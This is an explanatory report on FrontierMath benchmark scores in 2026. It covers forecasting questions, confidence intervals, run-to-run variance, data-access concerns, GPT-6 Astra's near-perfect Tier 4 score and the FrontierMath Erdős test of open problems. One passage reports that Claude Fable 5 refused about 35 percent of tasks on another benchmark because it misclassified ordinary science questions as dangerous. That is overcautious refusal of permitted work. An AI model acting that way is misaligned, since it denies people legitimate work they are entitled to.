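The corrected test matters to a forecaster only if the question counts it. Under Manifold's question on the best Tier 4 score of 2026, an updated version counts if it has "comparable difficulty". Whether v2 qualifies depends on what difficulty means. GPT-5.5's score doubled on v2, so the test is far easier if difficulty means how many problems a given model gets right. But the mathematics is about as hard as before, since most of the problems are unchanged and the rest are repaired versions of the originals.

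The second reading makes more sense because the question is about what AI systems can do. A wrong stored answer makes a problem impossible to get right without making the mathematics any harder. The rules of Manifold's question name Eli Lifland, a forecaster, as the judge, so the final decision is his.

The result depends heavily on whether v2 counts. If it does, Fable 5's score of 88 percent already puts the record in the range from 80 to 90, provided the model meets the question's spending limit. That would rule out every range below 80, where traders in May had placed 84 percent of their probability. If v2 does not count, the record would probably stay at 48 percent or lower, because Epoch AI now treats v1 as the old version and bases its headline scores on v2. Traders had given the range from 40 to 50 percent an 8 percent chance.

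Manifold's question about 80 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 has a stricter rule. Only the "original" benchmark counts, even if Epoch AI later adds tiers or problems. The creator wrote this rule before Tier 4 existed and was evidently thinking of additions. Version 2 corrects 123 problems and drops five, without adding any to the base set, and the rule does not mention corrections or removals.

In March 2026, the question's 58 traders put the chance at 47 percent. If v2 counts as the original benchmark, the 82 percent scored by GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released that month, is enough for Yes. If only the uncorrected problems count, Yes was practically impossible all along, because even a perfect solver would have scored about 60 percent on them.

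A forecaster can put the two possibilities together. Let c be the chance that the person settling the question accepts v2, P₂ the chance of reaching the threshold on v2, and P₁ the chance of reaching it on v1. Then

P(Yes) = c × P₂ + (1 − c) × P₁

From June 2026, P₁ was about 0 and P₂ about 1 for the question about 80 percent, so the probability of Yes was about c. Further progress in AI no longer mattered, and traders were betting on how the question's creator would interpret one word. For a question about 90 percent on Tier 4, P₁ was also close to 0, but P₂ was still uncertain. A forecaster who estimated P₂ at 80 percent and c at 90 percent should have put the probability of Yes at 72 percent.

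Metaculus took a third approach. Its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* covered four benchmarks, and it annulled only the part on FrontierMath Tier 4. Metaculus gives no reason on the question page. The change of version may well be why, since the question covered a period that ran past 12 June, but Metaculus may have had some other problem with the scores. Forecasters who had correctly guessed that the test was faulty, and that scores would jump once Epoch AI repaired it, got no credit for that on the annulled part.

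## June to August 2026: reading scores just below 90 percent

When Epoch AI released v2 on 12 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already solved 36 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, or 87.8 percent, one short of the number needed to pass 90 percent. Earlier in the year an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10 percent on the tier, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 problems in July, or 82.9 percent, and ranked second of 38 systems in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) of 11 July.

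On the logit scale, going from 36 solved problems to 37 is a step of 0.25, about one month of progress at the v1 trend of 0.26 a month. Fable 5's score of 87.8 percent comes from one run on 41 problems, but this calculation treats it as exact. Different problems of the same kind would have given a different score, and a second run on the same problems might have too. A forecaster needs to separate these two uncertainties, because the uncertainty about new problems is much larger, but most forecasting questions depend on reruns of the old ones.

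### New problems of the same kind

Suppose mathematicians wrote another 41 problems, just as hard. To estimate how Fable 5 would do, a forecaster can put a confidence interval around its success rate. The textbook formula, based on the central limit theorem, gives 78 to 98 percent for 36 of 41. It works badly near the ends of the scale. For a model that solved all 41 problems it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. For small benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

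(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. It gives 74 to 95 percent for Fable 5 and 69 to 91 percent for Sol. Even a perfect 41 would give 91 to 100.

Even a Tier 4 of 300 problems could not have shown that a model scoring 88 percent was really below 90. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Wilson intervals for a success rate of 0.88, almost exactly Fable 5's. The interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96 with 30 cases and from 0.84 to 0.91 with 300, so it still includes 0.90.

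The Bayesian method gives probabilities directly. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, then after Fable 5 solved 36 of 41 problems, there is a 24 percent chance that its true rate is above 90 percent. The chance that it would solve at least 37 of 41 new problems is higher, at 38 percent, because a model with a true rate of 87 percent can still solve that many by luck.

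Those figures would matter if Epoch AI replaced the problems before a question closed. As long as the 41 problems stay the same, the forecast depends on whether Fable 5, or a similar model, could solve one more of them.

### The same problems again

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two uncertainties with a short formula. Each problem has its own chance p of being solved in a run. If a tester draws N problems from a large pool and runs the model R times on each, the variance of the score is

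(1/N) × (B + W/R)

where B is the variance of p from problem to problem and W is the average of p(1 − p), the noise from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. If the problems are fixed, B drops out, leaving W/(NR).

A problem that a model always solves or never solves adds nothing to W, so W can be small even when the model's score is far from 0 or 100 percent. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent coin tosses would give an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. The runs used a low randomness setting, so FrontierMath scores may vary somewhat more.

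Suppose Fable 5 always solves 34 of the 41 problems, solves four others half the time, and never solves the last three. Its average score is then 34 + 2 = 36. To reach 37, it must solve at least three of the four uncertain problems. It does so in five of the 16 equally likely outcomes (four with three successes and one with four), so the chance is 31 percent. The standard deviation between runs on the same problems is one problem, or 2.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for a new set of problems.

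Other mixtures also average 36, with different chances of passing.

| Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | 37 or more in one run | 37 or more in the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 34 | 4, half the time | 3 | 31% | 68% |
| 32 | 8, half the time | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 0 | 41, each 88% of the time | 0 | 43% | 81% |

A single score of 36 is not enough to tell which row is right. Each of the two GPT-5 Pro runs on v1 solved two problems that the other missed. If a model solves a problem half the time, two runs will differ on that problem half the time, so these four differences suggest about eight such problems, as in the third row. But this is only one pair of runs, on a model with a much lower score, and Epoch AI did one of them through a web app with search.

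Scores on some benchmarks vary far more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one system on the same 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Independent variation on each task could produce a standard deviation of at most about 4.7 points. The extra spread may be partly due to chance, but that benchmark also uses a language model to grade the work, and the model writes new criteria for every run. FrontierMath's checking script grades the same answer the same way every time, so scores vary only because the tested model's answers do.

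That variation can still affect rankings. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared models over 30 runs each and found that their scores overlapped so much that a single run of each could put them in the wrong order. Fable 5 leads Sol by two problems. If each has four problems that it solves half the time, rerunning both would put Sol ahead about 4 percent of the time and produce a tie about 11 percent of the time. The order would be much less certain on a new set of problems.

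### Why a record overstates the model

Manifold's question on 2026 settles on the record score, so a model needs only one good run. If a model always solves 34 of the 41 problems, solves each of another four half the time, and never solves the other three, a single run has an 11 in 16 chance of falling short of 90 percent. The chance that at least one run reaches 90 percent is about 68 percent with three independent runs and 85 percent with five. The best of three runs averages 36.8 problems, compared with 36 for a single run, even though the model hasn't changed.

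A company may test the same model at several levels of reasoning effort and publish the best result, as OpenAI does. A small update to the model, or a rival model of about the same strength, provides another chance to reach 90 percent. But these extra runs are less likely to produce a score of 90 percent than three clean reruns would be, because lower reasoning effort usually lowers the average score, and no one has to rerun a model that missed 90 percent by one problem.

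Some of Fable 5's score is also probably luck, because it was the best of 38. If its true average is 35.5, with three problems solved half the time and four never solved, it has to solve all three uncertain problems to reach 37. The chance of reaching 37 then drops from 31 to 12.5 percent in one run, and from 68 to 33 percent for at least once in three runs.

The same reasoning applies after a model sets a record. If a model that averages 36 reaches 37 on a lucky run, a repeat run will fall below 90 percent more than two times in three. A question about the record has still resolved Yes, but it would be wrong to claim that the model averages 90 percent.

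### The problems that are left

Reruns help only with problems that a model can sometimes solve. In the worked example, Fable 5 can score at most 38. If it could never solve two of the four uncertain problems, its maximum would be 36, however many runs it had.

Solving one more hard problem can therefore matter more than a general improvement. Suppose the old model has a 31 percent chance of passing. If a new model solves each of the four uncertain problems 60 percent of the time instead of half the time, the chance rises to 48 percent. If it instead solves one of the three problems that the old model never solved, and does so every time with nothing else changed, the chance rises to 69 percent. Problems that a strong model never solves are probably the hardest in the set, so learning to solve one may take much longer than the average rate of progress suggests. A trend fitted to scores between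 20 and 80 percent mostly describes how fast models solved the easier problems.

The number of problems that any model had ever solved would have been useful here. If Sol had solved just one of the five problems that Fable 5 missed, the two models would together have solved 37, enough for 90 percent, and a slightly stronger model might soon do so alone. If Sol's seven failures included all five of Fable 5's, the case for expecting 90 percent soon would be weaker. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem only in September, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. At least one problem therefore remained unsolved all summer, but a model can fail four and still reach 90 percent.

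Results on other mathematics tests give some reason to expect that scores would not stall at 88 percent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the best scores on saturated benchmarks of different kinds. The top scores were nearly perfect on all the mathematics benchmarks with exact checkers, but levelled off well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. Majumdar argues that a mathematical problem normally contains everything needed to determine its answer, whereas what counts as good writing depends partly on the reader. The comparison covered only tests that models had already mastered, so it provides little evidence about how long the last few research problems would take. Majumdar's explanation also would not apply to faulty problems, and nobody outside Epoch AI could check whether any of Fable 5's five failures were on faulty problems.

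Whether Tier 4 was already saturated in July depends on how one counts its problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index from 0 to 1 that rises as the gap between the best and fifth-best scores shrinks. If GPT-5.5, at about 73 percent, was fifth, the index for Tier 4 was 0.61, which is moderate on the paper's scale. The formula deliberately treats benchmarks as smaller than they are so that very large ones do not dominate the comparison. Counting all 41 problems in full lowers the index to 0.04, which is low on the same scale.

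The index also uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score. In July that would have set the maximum for Tier 4 at 88 percent, when a forecaster was still trying to find out what the maximum was.

### Whether two scores come from the same test

This assumes that the runs differ only by chance. But testers also make many choices that affect a score, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that these choices make any two results hard to compare. When one problem separates 88 from 90 percent, even a minor choice can determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

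A model's score can depend a good deal on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes its messages back and forth. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Eleven points on Tier 4 would be four or five problems. The effect is probably smaller on Tier 4 under ordinary conditions, because a model needs little more than Python and a way to submit an answer. A more elaborate system can still raise scores a lot, as the AI co-mathematician did on v1.

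Reasoning effort is easier to compare. Epoch AI ran Fable 5 on its standard scaffold at maximum effort. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI also offers an ultra setting, in which four agents work in parallel. On the three benchmarks where OpenAI reports both ordinary and ultra scores for Sol, the ultra scores are 1.8 to 3.1 points higher. OpenAI gives no ultra score for FrontierMath, but a similar gain would add about one problem and still leave Sol two problems short of 37.

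Technical failures can lower or raise a score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong. The model's official score was 2 percent, or one problem. Later that year Epoch AI began to accept runs in which up to 2 percent of the problems had technical failures. If a failed problem is left out of the total, as probably happened with GPT-5.5 on v2, the percentage rises. Fable 5 solved 36 of 41 problems, so if one of the problems it missed had been left out, its score would have been 36 out of 40, or exactly 90 percent.

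*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. It misclassified science questions as dangerous biology or cybersecurity, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Pure mathematics should seldom trigger that safeguard. If it did on Tier 4, the score of 88 percent would understate Fable 5's ability, because some answers would have come from Opus 4.8, which scored only 56 percent.

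Epoch AI's usual setup has no web search, though Epoch AI considers searching fair because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too. Under Manifold's rules, however, internet access is an unfair advantage if the humans in the comparison don't have it. A record score that depended on search could therefore count for Epoch AI but not for Manifold.

The number of answers graded per problem makes a larger difference. In the worked example, the model averages 87.8 percent on pass@1. If it may submit two answers to each problem, it solves each uncertain one with probability 3/4, and its expected score rises to 34 + 3 = 37 of 41, or 90.2 percent. The model could also make many attempts in private and submit the most common answer. This is still pass@1, because only one answer per problem goes to the grader. If its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will be the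 most common on nearly all the problems that it solves half the time, and the score approaches 38 of 41. Voting fails where the model keeps making the same mistake, such as relying on a plausible assumption that it never checks.

The o3 scores show how large the combined effect of such choices can be. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that the model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's own result, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10 percent. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had changed since. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might also have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power.

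The change of problems probably does not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's figure may have come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If a system solved a quarter of the 180, or 45 problems, and nearly all of those were still in the larger set, it would have scored about 15 percent there even if it solved no others.

Epoch AI found no significant differences between the scores that companies reported for their top models on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and its own measurements. GPQA is multiple choice, so extra tools and a better scaffold help less than they do on FrontierMath. A forecaster should therefore discount a company's score more on a test where setup matters.

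The problem was smaller for the summer's two scores. Epoch AI had measured Fable 5's score itself. OpenAI announced Sol's score of 82.9 percent, which is 34 of the 41 problems in the full private set. OpenAI had never had access to all the private problems in v1, and if that was still true of v2, it needed Epoch AI's help to produce the figure.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

Another doubt is whether OpenAI's models could have learned answers in training, since OpenAI had access to part of the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems of the base set. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, partly because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose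 it. In a reply on the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training.

Outsiders cannot check whether a verbal agreement is being kept, but they can compare a model's scores on problems its developer could and could not see. On v1 of Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 18 percent of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 50 percent of the 20 held back. Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in these results.

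However, the comparison rests on only 15 solved problems, and it could miss a modest benefit from access if the held-back problems are easier for AI models. If GPT-5.2 Pro had solved only two of the 28 on its own and remembered the answers to three more, it would still have scored 18 percent on that set and 50 percent on the held-back 20. Scores from a company without access would help settle this. If a Google model also did much better on the held-back 20, the difference would be due to the problems. Epoch AI's posts on its Tier 4 records give separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

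On the base set, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52 percent of them and 42 percent of the rest, according to Epoch AI. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

The errors in v1 allow a better check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the stored answers would have repeated the wrong ones and earned points for them. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have earned points on only about 9 percent of the base-set problems that Epoch AI later changed, even though OpenAI had the solutions to most of the set. This evidence covers more than a hundred problems and makes wholesale memorisation very unlikely. It does not rule out that a model remembered a few answers, or that OpenAI trained it on similar problems.

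For v2, the benchmark's page says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems. Epoch AI gives no count for Tier 4 and no separate scores for the held-back problems. It removed seven private problems, so if it moved none of the others between the shared and held-back groups, the old counts imply that OpenAI can see between 21 and 28 of the remaining 41. Even if Sol knew the answer to every problem OpenAI can see, it must have solved at least 13 of 20 held-back problems at the low end of that range, or 6 of 13 at the high end. Anthropic has no access to any of the private problems, so this concern doesn't apply to Fable 5's score.

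## September 2026: a model passes 90 percent, and harder problems follow

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent. The model solved 40 of the 41 private problems, three more than it needed to pass 90 percent. The same table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 percent, the same as its predecessor Fable 5, and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2 percent. The only Google model listed, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has no Tier 4 score.

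OpenAI produced Astra's score itself, running the model in its research environment or through its API (the interface developers use). OpenAI's general note on methods gives no token limit for Tier 4.

OpenAI's practice of reporting each model's best result across effort levels probably doesn't explain Astra's score. A model that solved each problem 88 percent of the time, about Fable 5's rate, would solve 40 or more in a single run only about 3 percent of the time. OpenAI's access to part of the test doesn't explain the score either. If OpenAI can see between 21 and 28 of the 41 problems, as the v1 counts imply, Astra missed at most one of the 13 to 20 problems that OpenAI could not see. Astra has a 93 percent chance of a true success rate above 90 percent on new problems of the same kind, according to the same Bayesian method that gave Fable 5 a 24 percent chance.

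Astra may not have been the first model to pass 90 percent. 量子位 lists Fable 5 at 90.2 percent, or 37 of 41 problems. A rerun or a regraded answer could account for the extra problem, but neither outlet explains the difference. OpenAI's lower figure is better supported because it matches the 88 percent that The Decoder reported from Epoch AI's own test in June. The discrepancy could change the answer to a question about which company reached 90 percent first, but not to one about whether any model would do so in 2026.

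### The last unsolved problem

On 12 September 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the problem. Models had earlier solved two of his other problems with numerical shortcuts, but he said Astra's solution to this one was fairly close to his own.

AI systems had now solved every problem at least once, though not all in one run. Astra missed one problem in the run OpenAI reported. That may have been Pantone's problem, which Astra then solved on another attempt, or one that another model had solved.

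In June, a forecaster could not know how many of v2's 41 problems were still faulty. The result also implies that few if any are, because models almost never earn points on faulty FrontierMath problems. The highest achievable score on v2 is therefore close to 100 percent.

OpenAI's announcement has no score for Tiers 1 to 3. The highest score on those tiers in OpenAI's July table was Sol's 89 percent. Astra would very likely pass 90 percent, unless the base set still has many errors. A perfect solver would score below 90 percent only if at least 29 of the 285 problems were faulty.

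### Why the record rose in one step

The record went from 88 to 98 percent with no published score in between, partly because it changes only when somebody announces a result. OpenAI had an internal version of Astra at least a month before the release. On 1 August it published that version's new results on ten open problems, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi. Astra's ability may have grown gradually during training, but the chart of records shows only the finished model.

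The gain of ten percentage points also comes from only four problems. Going from 36 solved to 40 raises the logit by 1.7, about four months of progress at the v2 trend of 0.41 a month. The two results came less than three months apart, so progress seems to have sped up. But if Astra had missed two problems instead of one, the rise would have been 1.0, or about two and a half months of progress, which is roughly on trend.

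Astra's advance is smaller on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra's four-point gain over Sol corresponds to six more Tier 4 problems solved.

A modest improvement can let a model solve most of the last problems at once if they are of similar difficulty. Suppose each of the five problems that Fable 5 missed takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would solve such a problem in 11 percent of attempts, or about half a problem out of the five on average. At 98 percent per step, it would succeed in 82 percent of attempts and solve about four of the five on average. A single new generation of models could improve that much, but a smaller update might not help at all. Fable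 5.1, for instance, solved no more Tier 4 problems than Fable 5.

This was possible only because the June corrections had left the last five problems hard but sound. 量子位 reports that OpenAI first noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to help review the problems.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Two days before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of unsolved problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 on a website, of which 652 remained unsolved. For the test, he chose 68 of these that he considered important and difficult. His minimum standard was that a human who solved one could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

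An open problem has no stored answer to compare with, so the model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending 300 dollars or working for 72 hours.

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. The logit gap between Astra's scores on Tier 4 and on this test is about 7, compared with the earlier gap of about 1 or less between Tier 4 and the base set. A forecaster could not have predicted that gap from the results on the first four tiers.

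Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts, it solved five of the problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

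Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. The largest of the first n powers of two is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest number is about 22 percent of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that this share could not fall below some fixed limit above zero. Astra proved that the share can be made as small as one likes.

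That solution came in the official run but does not count towards the score of 2. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that they ran the test before OpenAI had published Astra's prices, so they measured its spending at Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually cost 545 to 572 dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom then counted only solutions that had cost 300 dollars or less at the true prices, which excluded problem 1 at 405 dollars. With a limit of 500 dollars, the official score would have been 3 of 68.

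More attempts raised the number of solved problems only from two to five. All the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars, about eleven times as much as the official run. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those two successes in the official run were not luck. The two problems it solved once in three tries might easily have stayed unsolved.

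The list was also harder for AI than a random sample of important Erdős problems, because Bloom could include only problems still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had already solved three to five others of the same calibre. If those had been on the list, AI would have solved 8 to 10 of 71 to 73 problems, or 11 to 14 percent, counting all attempts.

### Proofs, answers and objects

Tier 4 differs from FrontierMath Erdős in two main ways. The people who wrote Tier 4's problems already knew the answers, and the model has to submit only a final result. Either difference could explain why scores on FrontierMath Erdős are so much lower.

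Writing the proof in Lean can take enormous work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős' unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages, according to Epoch AI, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could find a correct argument on FrontierMath Erdős and run out of money while formalising it.

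First Proof comes between the two tests. It used ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but had not published, and it asked for ordinary written proofs, which expert referees graded. Adamczewski and Bloom report that when the organisers ran four AI systems on the problems in the second round, seven of the ten received at least one passing grade. This suggests that models can often prove research results when a short proof is already known, and that the Erdős problems are harder mainly because they are open and require work in Lean. But First Proof had only ten problems, and it tested different systems.

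Epoch AI's other test of unsolved mathematics, FrontierMath Open Problems, requires finding an object, such as a particular graph or polynomial, rather than writing a proof. The object is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. The test has 50 problems, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of them have no solution of the required kind. If 40 percent have none, a perfect solver could score only 60 percent, even if the test had no errors. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom do not say how many problems have been solved, so it is unclear how models with high Tier 4 scores do on this test.

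### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to thezvi, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to solve a problem even if it was open. The solutions took an average of three hours of computing. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems it tried.

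One major claimed result is that two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, down from a record of around n^2.37. Another is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. By one ranking that thezvi cites, the release settles 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

Mathematicians had not checked most of this work within the first days. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a computer has confirmed the reasoning, and readers mainly have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Experts must read the arguments in the rest. By the time thezvi wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, leaving 719. thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more if the model checked its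 work badly. That is some evidence that the model checks its work well, but a few days is very little time to read hundreds of papers, and mistakes in long proofs can go unnoticed for years.

### What a saturated tier implies for research

One view is that Astra's 97.6 percent has little bearing on research. To write a Tier 4 problem, a mathematician typically spends a few weeks on a small piece of research and compresses it into a question with a checkable answer. So someone has already solved the problem in weeks with existing methods. Many open problems have resisted experts for decades, and most require a proof of a general statement, which has no final answer to check. Researchers also have to choose what to prove, while Tier 4 gives the model the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often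 much harder than proving them.

This view explains the drop from 98 to 3 percent well, but it doesn't explain as well the problems that Astra did solve. If models could only recombine methods for questions known to be solvable, we would expect them to solve none of Bloom's 68, yet Astra disproved one of the oldest conjectures on the list. With Astra's announcement, OpenAI also released a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Defenders of the first view can answer that such results may come from combining known ideas in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that possibility, and add that experts need time to tell whether a solution contains an important new idea. But much human research also combines known ideas, so this defence considerably weakens the claim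 that the score has little bearing on research.

The opposite view is that high Tier 4 scores were an early sign of what came next. The company whose model saturated the tier published ten new results in August and hundreds in October. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged using AI also rose, from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may reflect a new willingness to mention AI, but that alone would hardly explain so many substantial contributions.

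The order of events fits this second view less well. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May, when the official Tier 4 record was still 48 percent. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and said he had found it with Fable 5. Both results came before Astra's score. thezvi reports that Sol and Fable 5 also each proved that non-sofic groups exist, one of OpenAI's ten August results, in an ordinary chat once people knew to ask. Anyone who waited for a model to pass 90 percent on Tier 4 would have missed the start of the change. A forecaster who watched the rise from 20 to 80 percent on the corrected problems would have done better, but those scores became available only in June.

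The second view also does not explain the zeros well. Fable 5 scored 88 percent on Tier 4 and helped to settle a famous conjecture, yet it solved none of Bloom's 68 problems. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5 percent, so Fable 5 may be closer to Astra than the scores suggest. Even so, a Tier 4 score of 88 or 98 percent is not enough to estimate a model's success rate on such problems.

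Much of the disagreement comes from comparing results obtained under different conditions. Under Epoch AI's standard limit of a million tokens, a Tier 4 attempt by Astra costs at most 50 dollars at OpenAI's listed prices, a sixth of the budget for an Erdős problem. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions cost roughly 2,000 dollars, or 200 each. The official run of FrontierMath Erdős cost about 10,000 dollars per solution, including the money spent on the 66 failures. OpenAI's figure covers only successes, and Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success.

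The choice of problems matters at least as much. Bloom fixed his list in advance and chose hard problems. OpenAI picked the problems it announced in August after seeing which attempts had worked. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's October figure of 9 percent is at least a share of a known total, but the 4,000 problems probably varied widely in difficulty, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the figure with Astra's 3 percent without knowing how hard they were.

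The October results also came from a newer model than Astra, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model that scores 97.6 percent on Tier 4 can do. Tier 4 cannot measure how much better the newer model is at research, because Astra left only one of the 41 problems unsolved.

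## How the forecasts turned out

The best scores at the end of 2025 were 40.7 percent on the base set and 18.8 percent on Tier 4, which settles the main questions about that year. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) gives both figures for 21 December, and Epoch AI reports that the Tier 4 record was still 19 percent when GPT-5.2 Pro broke it in January 2026.

### The forecasts for 2025

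The largest group of forecasters took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI reviewed the results. The median forecast among the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question was 40 percent, less than a percentage point from the actual record.

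Forecasters had a single day in March to answer Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025). Two other questions concerned scores that no model came near: Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* and Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. For Tier 4 there was Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4 by December 31st 2025?*

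| Forecast made | Platform | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | AI Digest | 353 | Best score in 2025 | Median 40% | 40.7% |
| Feb 2025 | Metaculus | 15 | Best score in 2025 | Median 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Last estimate | Metaculus | 22 | Best score in 2025 | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| Mar 2025 | Metaculus | 14 | 40% by 15 May 2025 | 18% | No |
| Before 2026 | Metaculus | 293 | Over 85% before 2026 | – | No |
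| Oct 2025 | Manifold | 113 | Best score in 2025 | 57% on 0 to 35, 9% on 40 to 45 | 40.7% |
| Dec 2025 | Manifold | 115 | Over 80% in 2025 | 2% | No |
| Oct 2025 | Manifold | 11 | Best Tier 4 score in 2025 | 50% on 10 to 20 | 18.8% |
| Dec 2025 | Manifold | 16 | Best Tier 4 score in 2025 | 61% on 10 to 20 | 18.8% |

For its question about 85 percent, Metaculus shows only the result, so the table has a dash. The three yes-or-no questions formally resolved No, and AI Digest settled its survey at 40.7 percent. For the other questions, the last column gives the record at the end of the year.

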